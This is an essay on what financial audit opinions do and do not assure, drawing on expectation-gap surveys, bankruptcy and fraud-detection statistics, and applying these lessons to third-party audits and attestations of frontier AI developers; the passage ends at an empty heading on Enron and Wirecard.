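# Why audit opinions can mislead and what that means for AI assurance

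## What an audit opinion says and what AI assurance borrows from it

An audit opinion is the formal conclusion an outside accountant signs after examining whether a company's financial statements follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders use those statements to judge the company, but they can't inspect its books and have reason to wonder whether its managers have made the figures look better than they are. If the auditor reports no material problem, the opinion is called "clean", or "unqualified" in the profession's terms.

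Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar credibility problem. Outsiders cannot check their safety claims because the evidence is in unpublished test results, internal records and the models themselves. Many researchers and lawmakers have turned to auditing as a remedy, and Illinois now requires outside audits of AI developers.

Accountants can offer such developers a general theory of assurance and an international standard, ISAE 3000, for applying it to subjects other than past accounts. In this theory, assurance is an independent party's conclusion, given for the benefit of readers, on whether a claim meets stated criteria. The text of the standard appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Shea Brown of BABL AI, a firm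 active in AI auditing, thinks the AI field should adopt it. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that accountants settled long ago how to structure independence, evidence and reports, and that AI lacks only the content to fill that structure.

### Three parties, criteria and evidence

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for whatever is being examined. In a financial audit, this is the company, whose managers also prepare the accounts. The practitioner, who in an audit is the auditor, examines the matter and signs a conclusion. The intended users are the people who read that conclusion and act on it. Under ISAE 3000, the company can be one of the intended users but not the only one, because the report is meant to give assurance to others.

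Either the company or the readers may hire the auditor under this structure, according to *Three party relationship*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. ICAEW also warns that when a company puts a report on its website, people outside the engagement may read it without understanding its purpose.

An auditor needs criteria to measure a claim against. For accounts, the criteria are a financial reporting framework, a long set of rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. For anything else, the auditor has to find suitable criteria or write them, and the choice can determine the conclusion. To take an example from ISAE 3000, one assessor of "customer satisfaction" might count resolved complaints and another might count repeat purchases, and the two could disagree about the same firm. The standard therefore requires criteria that are relevant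 to readers' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for different practitioners to get reasonably consistent results.

Nobody can audit the claim that a hiring algorithm is "fair", as Brown points out, but an auditor can test whether it selects candidates from different demographic groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Brown regards the shortage of settled criteria for such technical claims as the central weakness of AI assurance, because assessors mostly have to develop their own for each engagement and then judge whether those criteria are any good.

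Auditors then gather evidence by inspecting documents, recalculating figures, watching stock counts and asking banks to confirm balances. They generally give more weight to evidence from outside the company, and to what they observe themselves over what someone tells them. They do not check everything. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies. Its *AS 3101* gives the wording of the clean report, in which the auditor states that the work included examining evidence "on a test basis".

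Suppose an auditor draws 60 invoices at random from a very large pile. If 5% of the invoices are false, the chance of drawing none of the false ones is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. If only 1% are false, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. Random testing on this scale usually catches common errors but misses rare ones more often than not. Auditors compensate by focusing on the areas where they most expect problems, which helps if they have guessed right.

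### Materiality and levels of assurance

Auditors look only for material errors. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, an error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Materiality depends on the error's nature as well as its size, since a small payment can matter a great deal if it was a bribe. Auditors have no duty to find errors that aren't material.

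Outside accounting, the threshold is harder to set. ISAE 3000 gives the example of an organisation that complies with nine provisions of a law but breaks the tenth. The auditor has to judge whether the organisation complied with the law as a whole, which depends on how serious the tenth provision is. An AI developer, for example, might comply with every provision except the one about biological weapons.

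How sure must the auditor be? In a financial audit the target is reasonable assurance, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level. The reasoning behind it runs through audit risk, the risk that the auditor signs an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks commonly write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk. If an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and estimates a 50% chance that a material error has arisen and slipped past the company's checks, the auditor's tests can miss no more than one such error in ten. If the estimate is 20%, the tests can miss one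 in four. An auditor who underestimates that chance will therefore test too little. IFAC treats the assessment of these risks as professional judgment rather than precise measurement, and readers cannot work out a percentage from a signed opinion.

Limited assurance is cheaper than reasonable assurance. The auditor may examine fewer items and rely mostly on questioning staff and comparing figures over time. In a reasonable assurance report, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company has complied with a given law in all material respects. A limited assurance report states only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest it had not.

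Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance can range from just above an inconsequential increase in readers' confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so readers have to study the list of procedures to learn how much assurance the negatively worded conclusion gives. The report must also tell them that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The materiality threshold is the same for both levels, because it depends on what readers need and not on how much work the auditor does. When the European Union required audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms, it used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark and, as Brown recounts, demanded reasonable assurance.

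### The four opinions, and what a clean one leaves out

In an unqualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows. PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the three departures from an unqualified opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts are fair "except for" a named matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that they do not present the company fairly. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

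The choice of opinion depends on the problem and how much of the accounts it affects. An auditor who finds a material error gives a qualified opinion if the error is confined to part of the accounts and an adverse opinion if it affects them as a whole. An auditor who could not get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and the PCAOB ordinarily expects a disclaimer when the client has blocked a significant part of the work. The PCAOB also bars auditors from replacing "except for" with "subject to" in a qualified opinion, because it considers "subject to" neither clear nor forceful enough.

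Even a well-earned clean opinion covers less than its prominence suggests. It applies only to the financial statements. The annual report's chairman's letter and strategy pages are "other information", which AUASB's *ISA 720 Revised* says the opinion "does not cover". IFAC also states that the opinion does not assure the company's future viability, or the efficiency or effectiveness of its management. A badly run company therefore still deserves a clean opinion if it reports its finances honestly.

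Auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material fraud as well as material error. Fraud is harder to detect because the people who commit it forge documents and coordinate their stories, and IFAC concedes that ordinary audit procedures may fail against them. Auditors are not trained to detect forged documents and have no legal power to search. IFAC therefore holds that the later discovery of a fraud does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. That is a reasonable rule for judging auditors, but it does not help a shareholder who took the clean opinion to mean that there was no fraud.

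Auditors assess separately whether a company can stay in business. Companies normally draw up accounts on the going-concern basis, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISA 570 (Revised 2024) Going Concern* (2025) describes as the assumption that the business will continue to operate for the foreseeable future. The auditor must decide whether that assumption is appropriate and, under IRBA's *ISA 570 Revised*, whether there is a material uncertainty about the company's ability to keep operating. An auditor with substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming period, usually a year, adds a paragraph to the report. Researchers call this a going-concern opinion. Under PCAOB rules the paragraph does not change the opinion on the accounts, so an auditor can find the accounts fair and warn in the same report that the company may soon fail. An auditor who gives no warning is not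 predicting that the company will survive.

Auditors disclose much of this in the report itself, though readers may not get that far. For example, a specimen US report in BerryDunn's *SAS 134 Auditors Report 2021* describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance" and not a guarantee.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Nearly all of these opinions come from client-paid audits, in which the company under audit selects and pays the auditor. This arrangement puts pressure on auditor independence, the freedom from interests and relationships that could bias the auditor's judgment or report. The ethics code behind ISAE 3000 lists fees as a possible threat to independence, along with loans, family ties, long association with the client and the sale of other services.

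In the United States, the main structural answer is the audit committee, a small group of directors who are independent of management. Under a rule that the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted in April 2003, stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to meet the audit committee requirements. The committee must be "directly responsible" for the auditor's appointment, compensation, retention and oversight, as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. This takes those decisions away from the executives whose figures are being audited. But the committee members still sit on the client's board, the client still pays the fee, and outside readers neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the terms.

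### Four sentences about one AI developer

People who write about AI use "audit", "attestation", "certification" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. They are different products, and the easiest way to see it is to look at what the assessor signs. Take an invented developer, Larkfield AI, with a model named L3. Larkfield has published a safety policy under which it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release and holds back any model that crosses a set threshold. An assessor might sign this:

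> "We sent 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons to the 4 March version of L3, and it gave usable help with none of them."

That is a technical evaluation, a measurement of how a model behaves. It supports a claim about one version of L3, one set of requests and one view of what counts as "usable". It is good evidence against frequent failures, but a model that gives dangerous help once in every 10,000 such requests would still pass about nine times in ten. The sentence also contains no criterion, so the reader must decide whether zero in 1,000 is good enough. It does not cover what Larkfield does with the result.

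> "Larkfield's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001."

This is a certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI risks. The standard sets requirements for policies, governance structures, risk processes and documentation. The certificate supports the claim that Larkfield has such a system, but it doesn't support any claim about L3. Brown gives the example of a company that has excellent governance documents and a hiring model that produces biased results. An audit of the management system would not catch that bias.

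> "In our opinion, Larkfield's statement that it followed its safety policy throughout 2026 is fair in all material respects."

Here Larkfield has made a claim about itself and the assessor has concluded on that claim, which makes this an attestation. (A financial audit works the same way: managers prepare the accounts and the auditor gives an opinion on them.) If the work was sound, readers learn that the company did what it promised, which they could not have found out alone, but not whether the promise was worth making. Larkfield wrote the policy and set the threshold, and the assessor would give the same opinion even if no model could ever cross that threshold. ISAE 3000 offers some protection, since criteria that produce a misleading report do not count as suitable, but the practitioner judges whether the criteria are suitable.

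> "In our opinion, Larkfield's safety claims are accurate, and its systems and practices meet Standard X, in all material respects, as of 30 June."

This sentence comes closest to what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) means by an audit. The paper calls for the auditor to verify the developer's claims and also to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Readers can conclude more from this sentence than from the other three, because the standard comes from outside Larkfield and the auditor has looked beyond what Larkfield chose to present. It also requires the most, starting with a Standard X that is worth meeting.

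Two audits that end with that same sentence could still differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

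The date in the sentence matters more than it would in accounting. A company's accounts for last year describe a period that has closed, whereas Larkfield may change L3 next Tuesday. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its conditions explicitly and to expire when they no longer hold.

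"AI safety attestation" is a useful name for any signed third-party conclusion on an AI developer's safety claims, practices or legal compliance. The term covers certificates, narrow attestations and audits. It covers an evaluation result only when someone signs a conclusion about what the result means.

### Comfort documents

A signature is informative to the extent that the auditor would have withheld it if the claim were false. Suppose readers are 90% confident that Larkfield followed its policy, and the auditor always signs when the claim is true and signs half the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who knows this should become about 95% confident after seeing the signature. If the auditor signs 95% of the time when the claim is false, the reader's confidence should barely change.

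Now suppose a reader believes that the auditor lets through only 5% of false claims, when it actually lets through half. This reader will be more than 99% confident in the claim and will estimate the risk at about a tenth of its true level. For that reader the report is a comfort document, meaning one that reassures more than the evidence behind it justifies, even if every sentence in it is true. The certificate for Larkfield's management system also becomes a comfort document when a customer takes it to mean that L3 is safe.

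Whether a signed conclusion gives readers true information they lacked or only reassures them depends on how often auditors sign off on false claims and how often readers think they do. Financial auditing has a long record of evidence on both, including decades of surveys on the expectation gap, the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver.

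## Survey evidence on what readers think an audit promises

The phrase "expectation gap" came from Carl Liggio, general counsel of the audit firm Arthur Young & Company, who used it in 1974 for the difference between the performance accountants had in mind and what users of accounts had in mind. The American accountants' institute set up the Cohen Commission to find out whether the gap was real, and in 1978 the commission concluded that it was. *The Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1996) traces this history and quotes Tweedie's 1987 list of what the public seemed to want, which included a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net.

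Brenda Porter, who surveyed New Zealanders about auditors in 1989, thought Liggio's definition was too narrow because it didn't allow for auditors doing their existing job badly. She compared what society expects from auditors with what it thinks it gets, and divided the gap into three parts.

### How Porter divided the gap

Porter worked from a list of 30 possible auditor duties. Kumari and Ajward expanded it to 49 for a survey in Sri Lanka, reported in *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?* The paper includes enough of their calculations to show how the method works. They collected 1,025 usable questionnaires from auditors, company officers, investors, lenders, regulators, students and the general public. They asked respondents whether auditors currently have each duty, whether auditors should have it, and how well auditors perform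 it on a scale from one to five.

Porter counts an existing duty of auditors, such as reporting a client's failure to keep proper records, as deficiently performed if outsiders give auditors an average mark of 2.9 or less for it and at least 20% of a group consider the work substandard.

Sri Lankan auditors have no duty to report on a company's internal controls, so the lack of such a report is not poor performance. The researchers must decide whether people can reasonably expect one. In principle they should weigh the costs and benefits of each duty, but no formal analysis of that kind exists, so they look for agreement between two groups with opposed interests: company officers, who know what an audit costs and would rather limit it, and the investors, lenders and others who benefit from it. If both groups on balance want auditors to have the duty, the researchers class its absence as a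 deficient standard. If they do not, as with a guarantee that the company is solvent, the researchers class it as an unreasonable expectation.

Kumari and Ajward measured each of the three parts by adding up the percentages of outsiders whose expectations went unmet on each of its duties. The ten performance duties totaled 413 points, the fifteen standards duties 898, and the eight unreasonable duties 306. Each part's share is its points divided by the total of 1,617.

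Other researchers have used the same breakdown. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews 88 survey-based articles and gives Porter's shares alongside those Masoud found in Libya in 2017.

| Survey | Deficient performance | Deficient standards | Unreasonable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter, New Zealand, 1989 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Masoud, Libya, 2017 | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Kumari and Ajward, Sri Lanka | 25% | 56% | 19% |

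In all three countries, about half the gap or more came from things that people reasonably want but no rule requires. The exact shares are less reliable because they depend on which duties the researchers listed. In Sri Lanka, the eight unreasonable duties contributed about 38 points each, and adding five similar duties to the questionnaire would have raised their share from 19% to about 27% without any change in public opinion. Six other duties passed the test of reasonableness but appear in none of the three totals. Kumari and Ajward also counted "can't judge" answers together with "poorly" answers when they applied the 20% threshold, which may explain part of their higher figure for performance.

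Rules also differ between countries and change over time, so the same complaint can fall into different categories. A complaint about internal controls counts as deficient standards where auditors have no duty to report on them, but as deficient performance where the law imposes that duty.

Comparisons between Britain and New Zealand show how unstable each cause's share of the gap can be. Porter and Gowthorpe's *Audit expectation*, a report for the Scottish accountants' institute (ICAS), compared the UK in 1999 with New Zealand in 1989 and 1999. The two countries' gaps were similar in size, but the main cause was unreasonable expectations in the UK and deficient standards in New Zealand. *Audit expectation-performance gap revisited* (Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville, 2012) extended the comparison to 2008. By then, according to Quick, the British gap had narrowed substantially and New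 Zealand's had widened slightly, leaving New Zealand's 40% wider. The list of duties had meanwhile grown from 30 to 51 and then to 55.

Porter's gap measures disappointment, so it doesn't fit comfort documents well. A shareholder who believes that auditors guarantee solvency, and that they do it well, thinks she is getting what she expects. By Porter's definition she has no expectation gap, although she is badly misled. *What Do You Expect?* (2010) distinguishes between expectations that are beliefs about what auditors will do and expectations that are desires about what they should do. A reader who merely wishes that auditors caught every fraud can still read a clean opinion correctly.

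### What readers believe

*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by the global accountants' body ACCA, reports a survey of 11,000 members of the public, 1,000 in each of 11 countries. The survey asked separately what people believed auditors do and what they wanted auditors to do. When asked what auditors do, 34% picked the correct description, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. The three wrong answers all had the auditor "verify" the accounts in some way. Random guessing among the four answers would have scored 25%, the same as the British score. Greece scored highest, at 48%.

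That question may exaggerate the public's ignorance. Someone who thinks an auditor verifies that accounts contain no material mistakes has missed the difference between an opinion and a verification, but still understands a good deal about audits. The answers about company failure are more worrying, because auditors don't promise to prevent it. When asked whether there would be no company failures if auditors did their job as they should, 55% of respondents said yes. In Malaysia 75% did, while most people in Canada and New Zealand said no. The true figure may be lower, since blunt questions like this tend to attract agreement.

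People wanted even more from audits than they thought audits promised. ACCA found that 70% wanted audits to evolve to prevent company failures, and 35% wanted auditors always to detect and report any fraud. Only about a third would accept even a small increase in fees to pay for the changes they recommended. Quick reports similar results from an older survey of American investors, by Epstein and Geiger in 1994, in which 47% wanted absolute assurance against material errors and 71% wanted it against material fraud.

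People who use accounts for a living often understand what an audit promises better than other readers do. In 1988, Campbell and Mutchler found that American lending officers and auditors differed little over the auditor's role when a company's survival was in doubt. Other results in Quick's review are less reassuring. In 2012, Bedard and colleagues found that professional investors were better than amateurs at identifying which parts of a company's reporting had been audited, but many in both groups thought the audit covered information outside the financial statements. In the Netherlands, Boterenbrood found in 2017 that even the people who prepare accounts assumed a lower materiality threshold than auditors did, meaning they thought auditors were looking for smaller errors.

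In 2009, Noghondari and Foong found that Iranian bank loan officers with a wider expectation gap made worse lending decisions. Accounting knowledge narrowed the gap, but job experience did not. The study cannot rule out that weaker loan officers were worse at both understanding audits and making lending decisions.

### The dispute over blame

The profession has usually blamed the gap on the public for expecting too much and knowing too little. Gloeck and de Jager summed up its plea as "don't expect too much (but of course pay us well!)". If the profession is right, the remedy is to teach people what auditors do. Humphrey and colleagues called this the defensive response in 1992, as opposed to a constructive one in which auditors take on more of what people want from them. In a passage from the same year that Pierce and Kilcommins quote, Sikka and colleagues more harshly described education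 as the profession's wish to narrow the gap "on its own terms".

Porter's figures support the critics, since two-thirds of the gap she measured came from standards and performance. The MacDonald Commission, established by Canada's own accountants' institute, also supported them. In 1988 it acknowledged that the public was largely ignorant of auditors' responsibilities, but judged most of the public's expectations reasonable and achievable. The critics' case is weakest in how it defines "reasonable". In surveys like Porter's, an expectation counts as reasonable if company officers and users both like the idea, but neither group is told what it would cost.

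History also supports the critics on fraud. Quick recounts that the main purpose of an audit was once to find embezzlement. Regulators later shifted the emphasis to whether the accounts were fair, then gradually restored duties on fraud after a series of scandals. Readers who expect auditors to look for fraud are therefore asking for something auditors used to offer.

Parts of the auditing establishment have since changed their position. ACCA says that some in the profession may have used public ignorance as a reason to resist change, and it rejects that argument. Sir Donald Brydon, who led a review of British auditing in 2019, considered how an auditor could give a clean opinion on accounts that contained a material fraud. In a passage reproduced in Accountancy Age's *Brydon and the audit gap*, he wrote that relying on users to understand the limits of the auditor's work "is not a satisfactory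 answer".

Some evidence suggests that teaching people about auditing reduces their misunderstanding of it. Pierce and Kilcommins gave a questionnaire to five groups of Irish business students at the start of an academic year and again near the end, and collected 818 responses. Misunderstanding fell significantly on all four topics tested (duties, ethics and law, liability, and the audit report) among the groups that had studied auditing, but not among the other groups. The students were not randomly assigned to courses, but the comparison groups make it unlikely that the passage of time alone explains the improvement.

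People who know more about auditing also seem to ask less of it. In ACCA's survey, 46% of people who described the auditor's role correctly accepted the present limits on detecting fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify accuracy. This gap may overstate the effect of knowledge, because the correct description and the answer accepting those limits were both long and hedged, and a careful reader would be drawn to both.

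### Longer audit reports

Few shareholders will take a course in auditing, so regulators have tried to educate readers through the audit report, by adding explanations of what the auditor did and who is responsible for what.

Early experiments with revised audit reports had mixed results. When Hatherly, Innes and Brown showed British MBA students an expanded report in 1991, the students' perceptions changed, but they also came to expect more on matters the report did not mention. The researchers called this a halo effect and thought it might widen the gap between users' and auditors' views. *The expanded audit report* (1997), by the same researchers, found that with the old short report, auditors and users differed significantly on 14 of 18 aspects of an audit. The longer version narrowed the gap overall, according to Quick, though it moved users further from auditors on some points. In Australia,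 Monroe and Woodliff found in 1994 that new wording removed some differences and created others.

Auditors worldwide later adopted a report with detailed explanations under the international standard ISA 700. *Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700* (2009) found that the explanations did not reduce the gap and in part made it worse.

More recent reforms have required auditors to write about the particular company instead of auditing in general. From 2013, auditors of many large British listed companies had to describe the main risks of material misstatement they had identified. Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) found that investors already knew about most of the risks from earlier company disclosures, which is a likely reason. According to Quick, research on "key audit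 matters", the international version of these disclosures, has also often found no significant effect. He also warns that readers may mistake a key audit matter for a qualification of the opinion.

Market studies mostly measure the behaviour of well-informed investors, who had the least to learn from longer audit reports. Britain's competition authority has pointed out that the general public, who could learn more, rarely reads them. Longer reports could still help someone in between, such as a small lender who reads the accounts but not the financial press, though the evidence for this is weak. The halo effect reported by Hatherly and his colleagues is a reason to test any new wording on readers before relying on it.

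### What people infer from AI labels

Research on AI certificates and labels is thin. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI, and found that a label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. A label should have that effect if it rests on good evidence, but a comfort document would have it too.

An experiment could separate the two by showing one group the certificate for Larkfield's management system and another group the test results for L3, then asking both how likely L3 is to give dangerous help. If both groups gave the same answer, they would be treating any official-looking document as general approval. This evidence would be more useful to AI regulators than another survey of whether people like labels.

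Financial auditing offers mixed hints about how readers might interpret AI assurance. The investors in Bedard and colleagues' survey thought the audit also covered information presented beside it, and an AI developer's customers could easily do the same. But Schelluch and Gay, who studied assurance on financial forecasts in Australia in 2006, found that users thought the forecasts less reliable than the auditors did. AI safety claims are more like forecasts than like past accounts, because both concern things that have not happened yet. Readers may be warier of an unfamiliar kind of assurance than of a familiar one.

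### Perceived and actual failures

None of these surveys can establish whether audit opinions are wrong. When outsiders in Sri Lanka rated auditors poorly, they were judging work they had mostly never seen, and many admitted that they couldn't judge it. The 25% share for deficient performance is a share of public dissatisfaction, so it does not mean that a quarter of audits were bad.

The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, mapped groups by their involvement in audits and their confidence in them. It found audit professionals high on both and journalists and academics low on both. The professionals may be confident because they have seen the work or because it is their own, so their confidence is not good evidence that audits are reliable. To find out how often confidence in clean opinions is justified, researchers have to compare those opinions with what later happened to the companies.

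## How often clean opinions come before failure

One way to test audit opinions is to look up what auditors wrote about companies that later went bankrupt. Researchers who do this usually count an opinion as clean only if it is unqualified and carries no going-concern warning.

An auditor can fail to warn about a company that then collapses, or warn about one that survives. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, follow other researchers in calling both "errors", but don't think either is necessarily a mistake by the auditor. Auditing standards have never required auditors to predict whether a client will survive.

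### Failures without a warning

American auditors warn about roughly half of the companies that go bankrupt. In *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, Ryu and Clifton identified 462 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1990 and March 2020 and checked the audit opinions from about 15 months before each filing. Auditors had warned about 227 of them, or 49%. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute article, an estimated 40–50% of companies that have gone bankrupt since 1988 received no warning.

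The rate varied over time and between the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and their smaller competitors:

| Audit years | Warned by Big Four | Warned by other auditors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | 73 of 140 (52%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 52% |
| 2003–2012 | 37 of 93 (40%) | 48 of 63 (76%) | 54% |
| 2013–2016 | 13 of 41 (32%) | 15 of 37 (41%) | 36% |
| 2017–2019 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 21 of 32 (66%) | 45% |

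The Big Four's rate halved, although the last figure is based on so few companies that the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 43%. The smaller firms look much better from 2003 onwards, but they tend to audit smaller and weaker companies, where warnings are common. The table also doesn't account for unnecessary warnings, so an auditor who warned every client would score 100%.

British auditors seem to have done worse. *Reward for failure*, a report by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues from the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, examined the 250 largest publicly traded companies that entered liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter had received a going-concern warning or a modified opinion with their last accounts. KPMG's clients had received one most often, at 38%, and EY's least often among the Big Four, at 20%. The rate for firms outside the Big Four was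 17%, so the American ranking does not hold in Britain. Brackley and colleagues caution against reading much into the British ranking, because KPMG and Deloitte had audited the weaker companies in the sample.

Some of these failures may have been hard to predict, since only 40% of the companies had reported a loss in their last accounts. Owners in Britain can also put a solvent company into liquidation to close it down, and if the sample includes any such companies, their auditors had nothing to warn about. But auditors also gave no warning about 19 of the 39 companies that had reported both a loss and debts greater than their assets, which is much harder to excuse.

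Brackley and colleagues consider it better to warn about a company that survives than to miss one that fails, so they think auditors should warn more readily. They may be right, but they studied only failed companies, so they can't show how many sound companies would get warnings if auditors lowered their threshold.

ICAEW replied that British audits had improved since the outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in 2018. It did not dispute the count of warnings, but it complained that the researchers had paid too little attention to company directors and to the government's retreat from audit reform. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government abandoned the reforms it had promised after Carillion, saying they would cost companies too much.

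### Warnings without a failure

Auditors issue far more going concern warnings than there are bankruptcies. In the 2025 financial year, 19.6% of audit opinions on US-listed companies carried one, according to *Going concern opinions*, a review of more than 6,700 annual reports by the software company Ideagen. That is about 1,300 warnings.

More than 70% of the warnings went to companies that had also received one the year before. So at least about 900 companies stayed in business long enough after a warning to be audited again. Unless auditors had issued 40% more warnings the year before, most of the companies they warned about that year survived. The true survival rate is higher still, because this count leaves out companies that recovered and no longer needed a warning.

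Ideagen found warnings in 36% of opinions on small companies and 0.3% of opinions on the largest ones. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of 2023's Biggest Bankruptcies Lacked Key Warnings* (2024) reports that neither managers nor auditors had raised substantial doubt about nearly half of the 20 largest public companies that went bankrupt in 2023. More than half of the 20 did get a warning, a much higher share than the 0.3% for the largest companies. This is probably because US regulators classify companies by the market value of their shares, and a company close to bankruptcy has often already dropped out of the top class.

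### What a clean opinion tells the reader

Even when auditors miss half of all failures, a company with a clean opinion can still be very unlikely to fail. Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 companies and that 10 of them fail within a year. The auditors gave warnings to 5 of those 10 and to 50 companies that survived. Of the 945 companies with clean opinions, 5 failed, or about 0.5%, compared with 5 of the 55 companies with warnings, or about 9%.

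Before reading any opinion, an investor should put each company's chance of failure at 1%. A clean opinion lowers that to 0.5% and a warning raises it to 9%, so she learns much more from a warning. The 99.5% survival rate among companies with clean opinions is only slightly higher than the 99% rate among all the companies. An auditor who never warned anyone would tell her nothing, yet would be wrong only 10 times in 1,000, compared with 55 times for the auditors in the example.

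Published American rates can replace most of the invented ones. If auditors warn about 49.1% of companies that are about to go bankrupt and 19.6% of all companies, the relative risks are:

risk after a warning = 49.1 ÷ 19.6 ≈ 2.5 times the average

risk after a clean opinion = (100 − 49.1) ÷ (100 − 19.6) ≈ 0.63 times the average

These ratios don't depend on how many companies fail. If 10 in 1,000 companies fail, as before, the chance of failure is about 0.6% after a clean opinion and about 2.5% after a warning. Real auditors therefore separate weak companies from strong ones less sharply than the imaginary auditors, mainly because real auditors warn about many more companies that survive.

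The ratios are rough because they combine bankruptcies from 1990 to 2020 with warnings from 2025, and mix large companies with small ones. They may also understate how well the warnings predict failure, because a small company can go out of business without filing for bankruptcy.

### Fraud and misstated accounts

Auditors' success at finding fraud is harder to measure than their success with bankruptcies, because a successful fraud leaves no public record.

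Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 exposed cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read around 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed it. (The frauds are "alleged" because the lawsuits settled before a verdict.) In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own management or board. Auditors exposed 10.5% of those, employees 17%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each.

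Auditors may catch more than a tenth of frauds, because the count leaves out cases where an auditor made managers correct false figures before publication and so prevented a scandal. About 35% of the cases also concerned the concealment of another offence, such as price fixing at the auction house Sotheby's, and an auditor might have no way of finding such offences in the accounts.

Still, auditors had apparently been missing frauds they could have found by looking harder. Their share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. But both percentages come from only about 16 cases in total, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and it may not be real.

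The same three researchers later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud had gone undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After it collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's former clients for frauds like Enron's.

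Suppose a share *f* of companies commit fraud, and someone normally detects a share *d* of those frauds. Among the clients of other auditors, the share of companies caught is *f* × *d*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is *f*. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimates of *d* ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of fraud. They preferred an estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which implies that about two in three frauds went undetected.

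That figure rests on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the estimate exaggerates how much fraud stayed hidden elsewhere. Andersen's clients were no more likely to be caught before 2001, but this is weak evidence, since a lax auditor might have had more fraud among its clients and caught less of it. Statistical scores for suspicious accounts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone being caught, and they were no worse for Andersen's clients. Nor were those companies caught more often in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. The other main assumption is that this scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients. If some stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is below a third and the estimate understates hidden fraud. A remaining worry is that nervous new auditors may have demanded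 corrections to borderline accounting that others would have let pass.

At any given time, about 3.4% of large US companies were engaged in an alleged securities fraud that later came out. If only a third of frauds come out, the true figure is about 10%. The researchers also applied the method to restatements, which are corrections a company makes to accounts it has already published. Leaving out clerical errors, they estimated that 41% of companies misreport their finances in an average year. Many of those misstatements may have been too small to matter to an investor. But US regulators generally don't accept annual accounts without an unqualified opinion, so most of these companies must have had one. An investor reading that opinion had far more reason to worry about false figures than about bankruptcy in the coming year.

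### Enron, Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank

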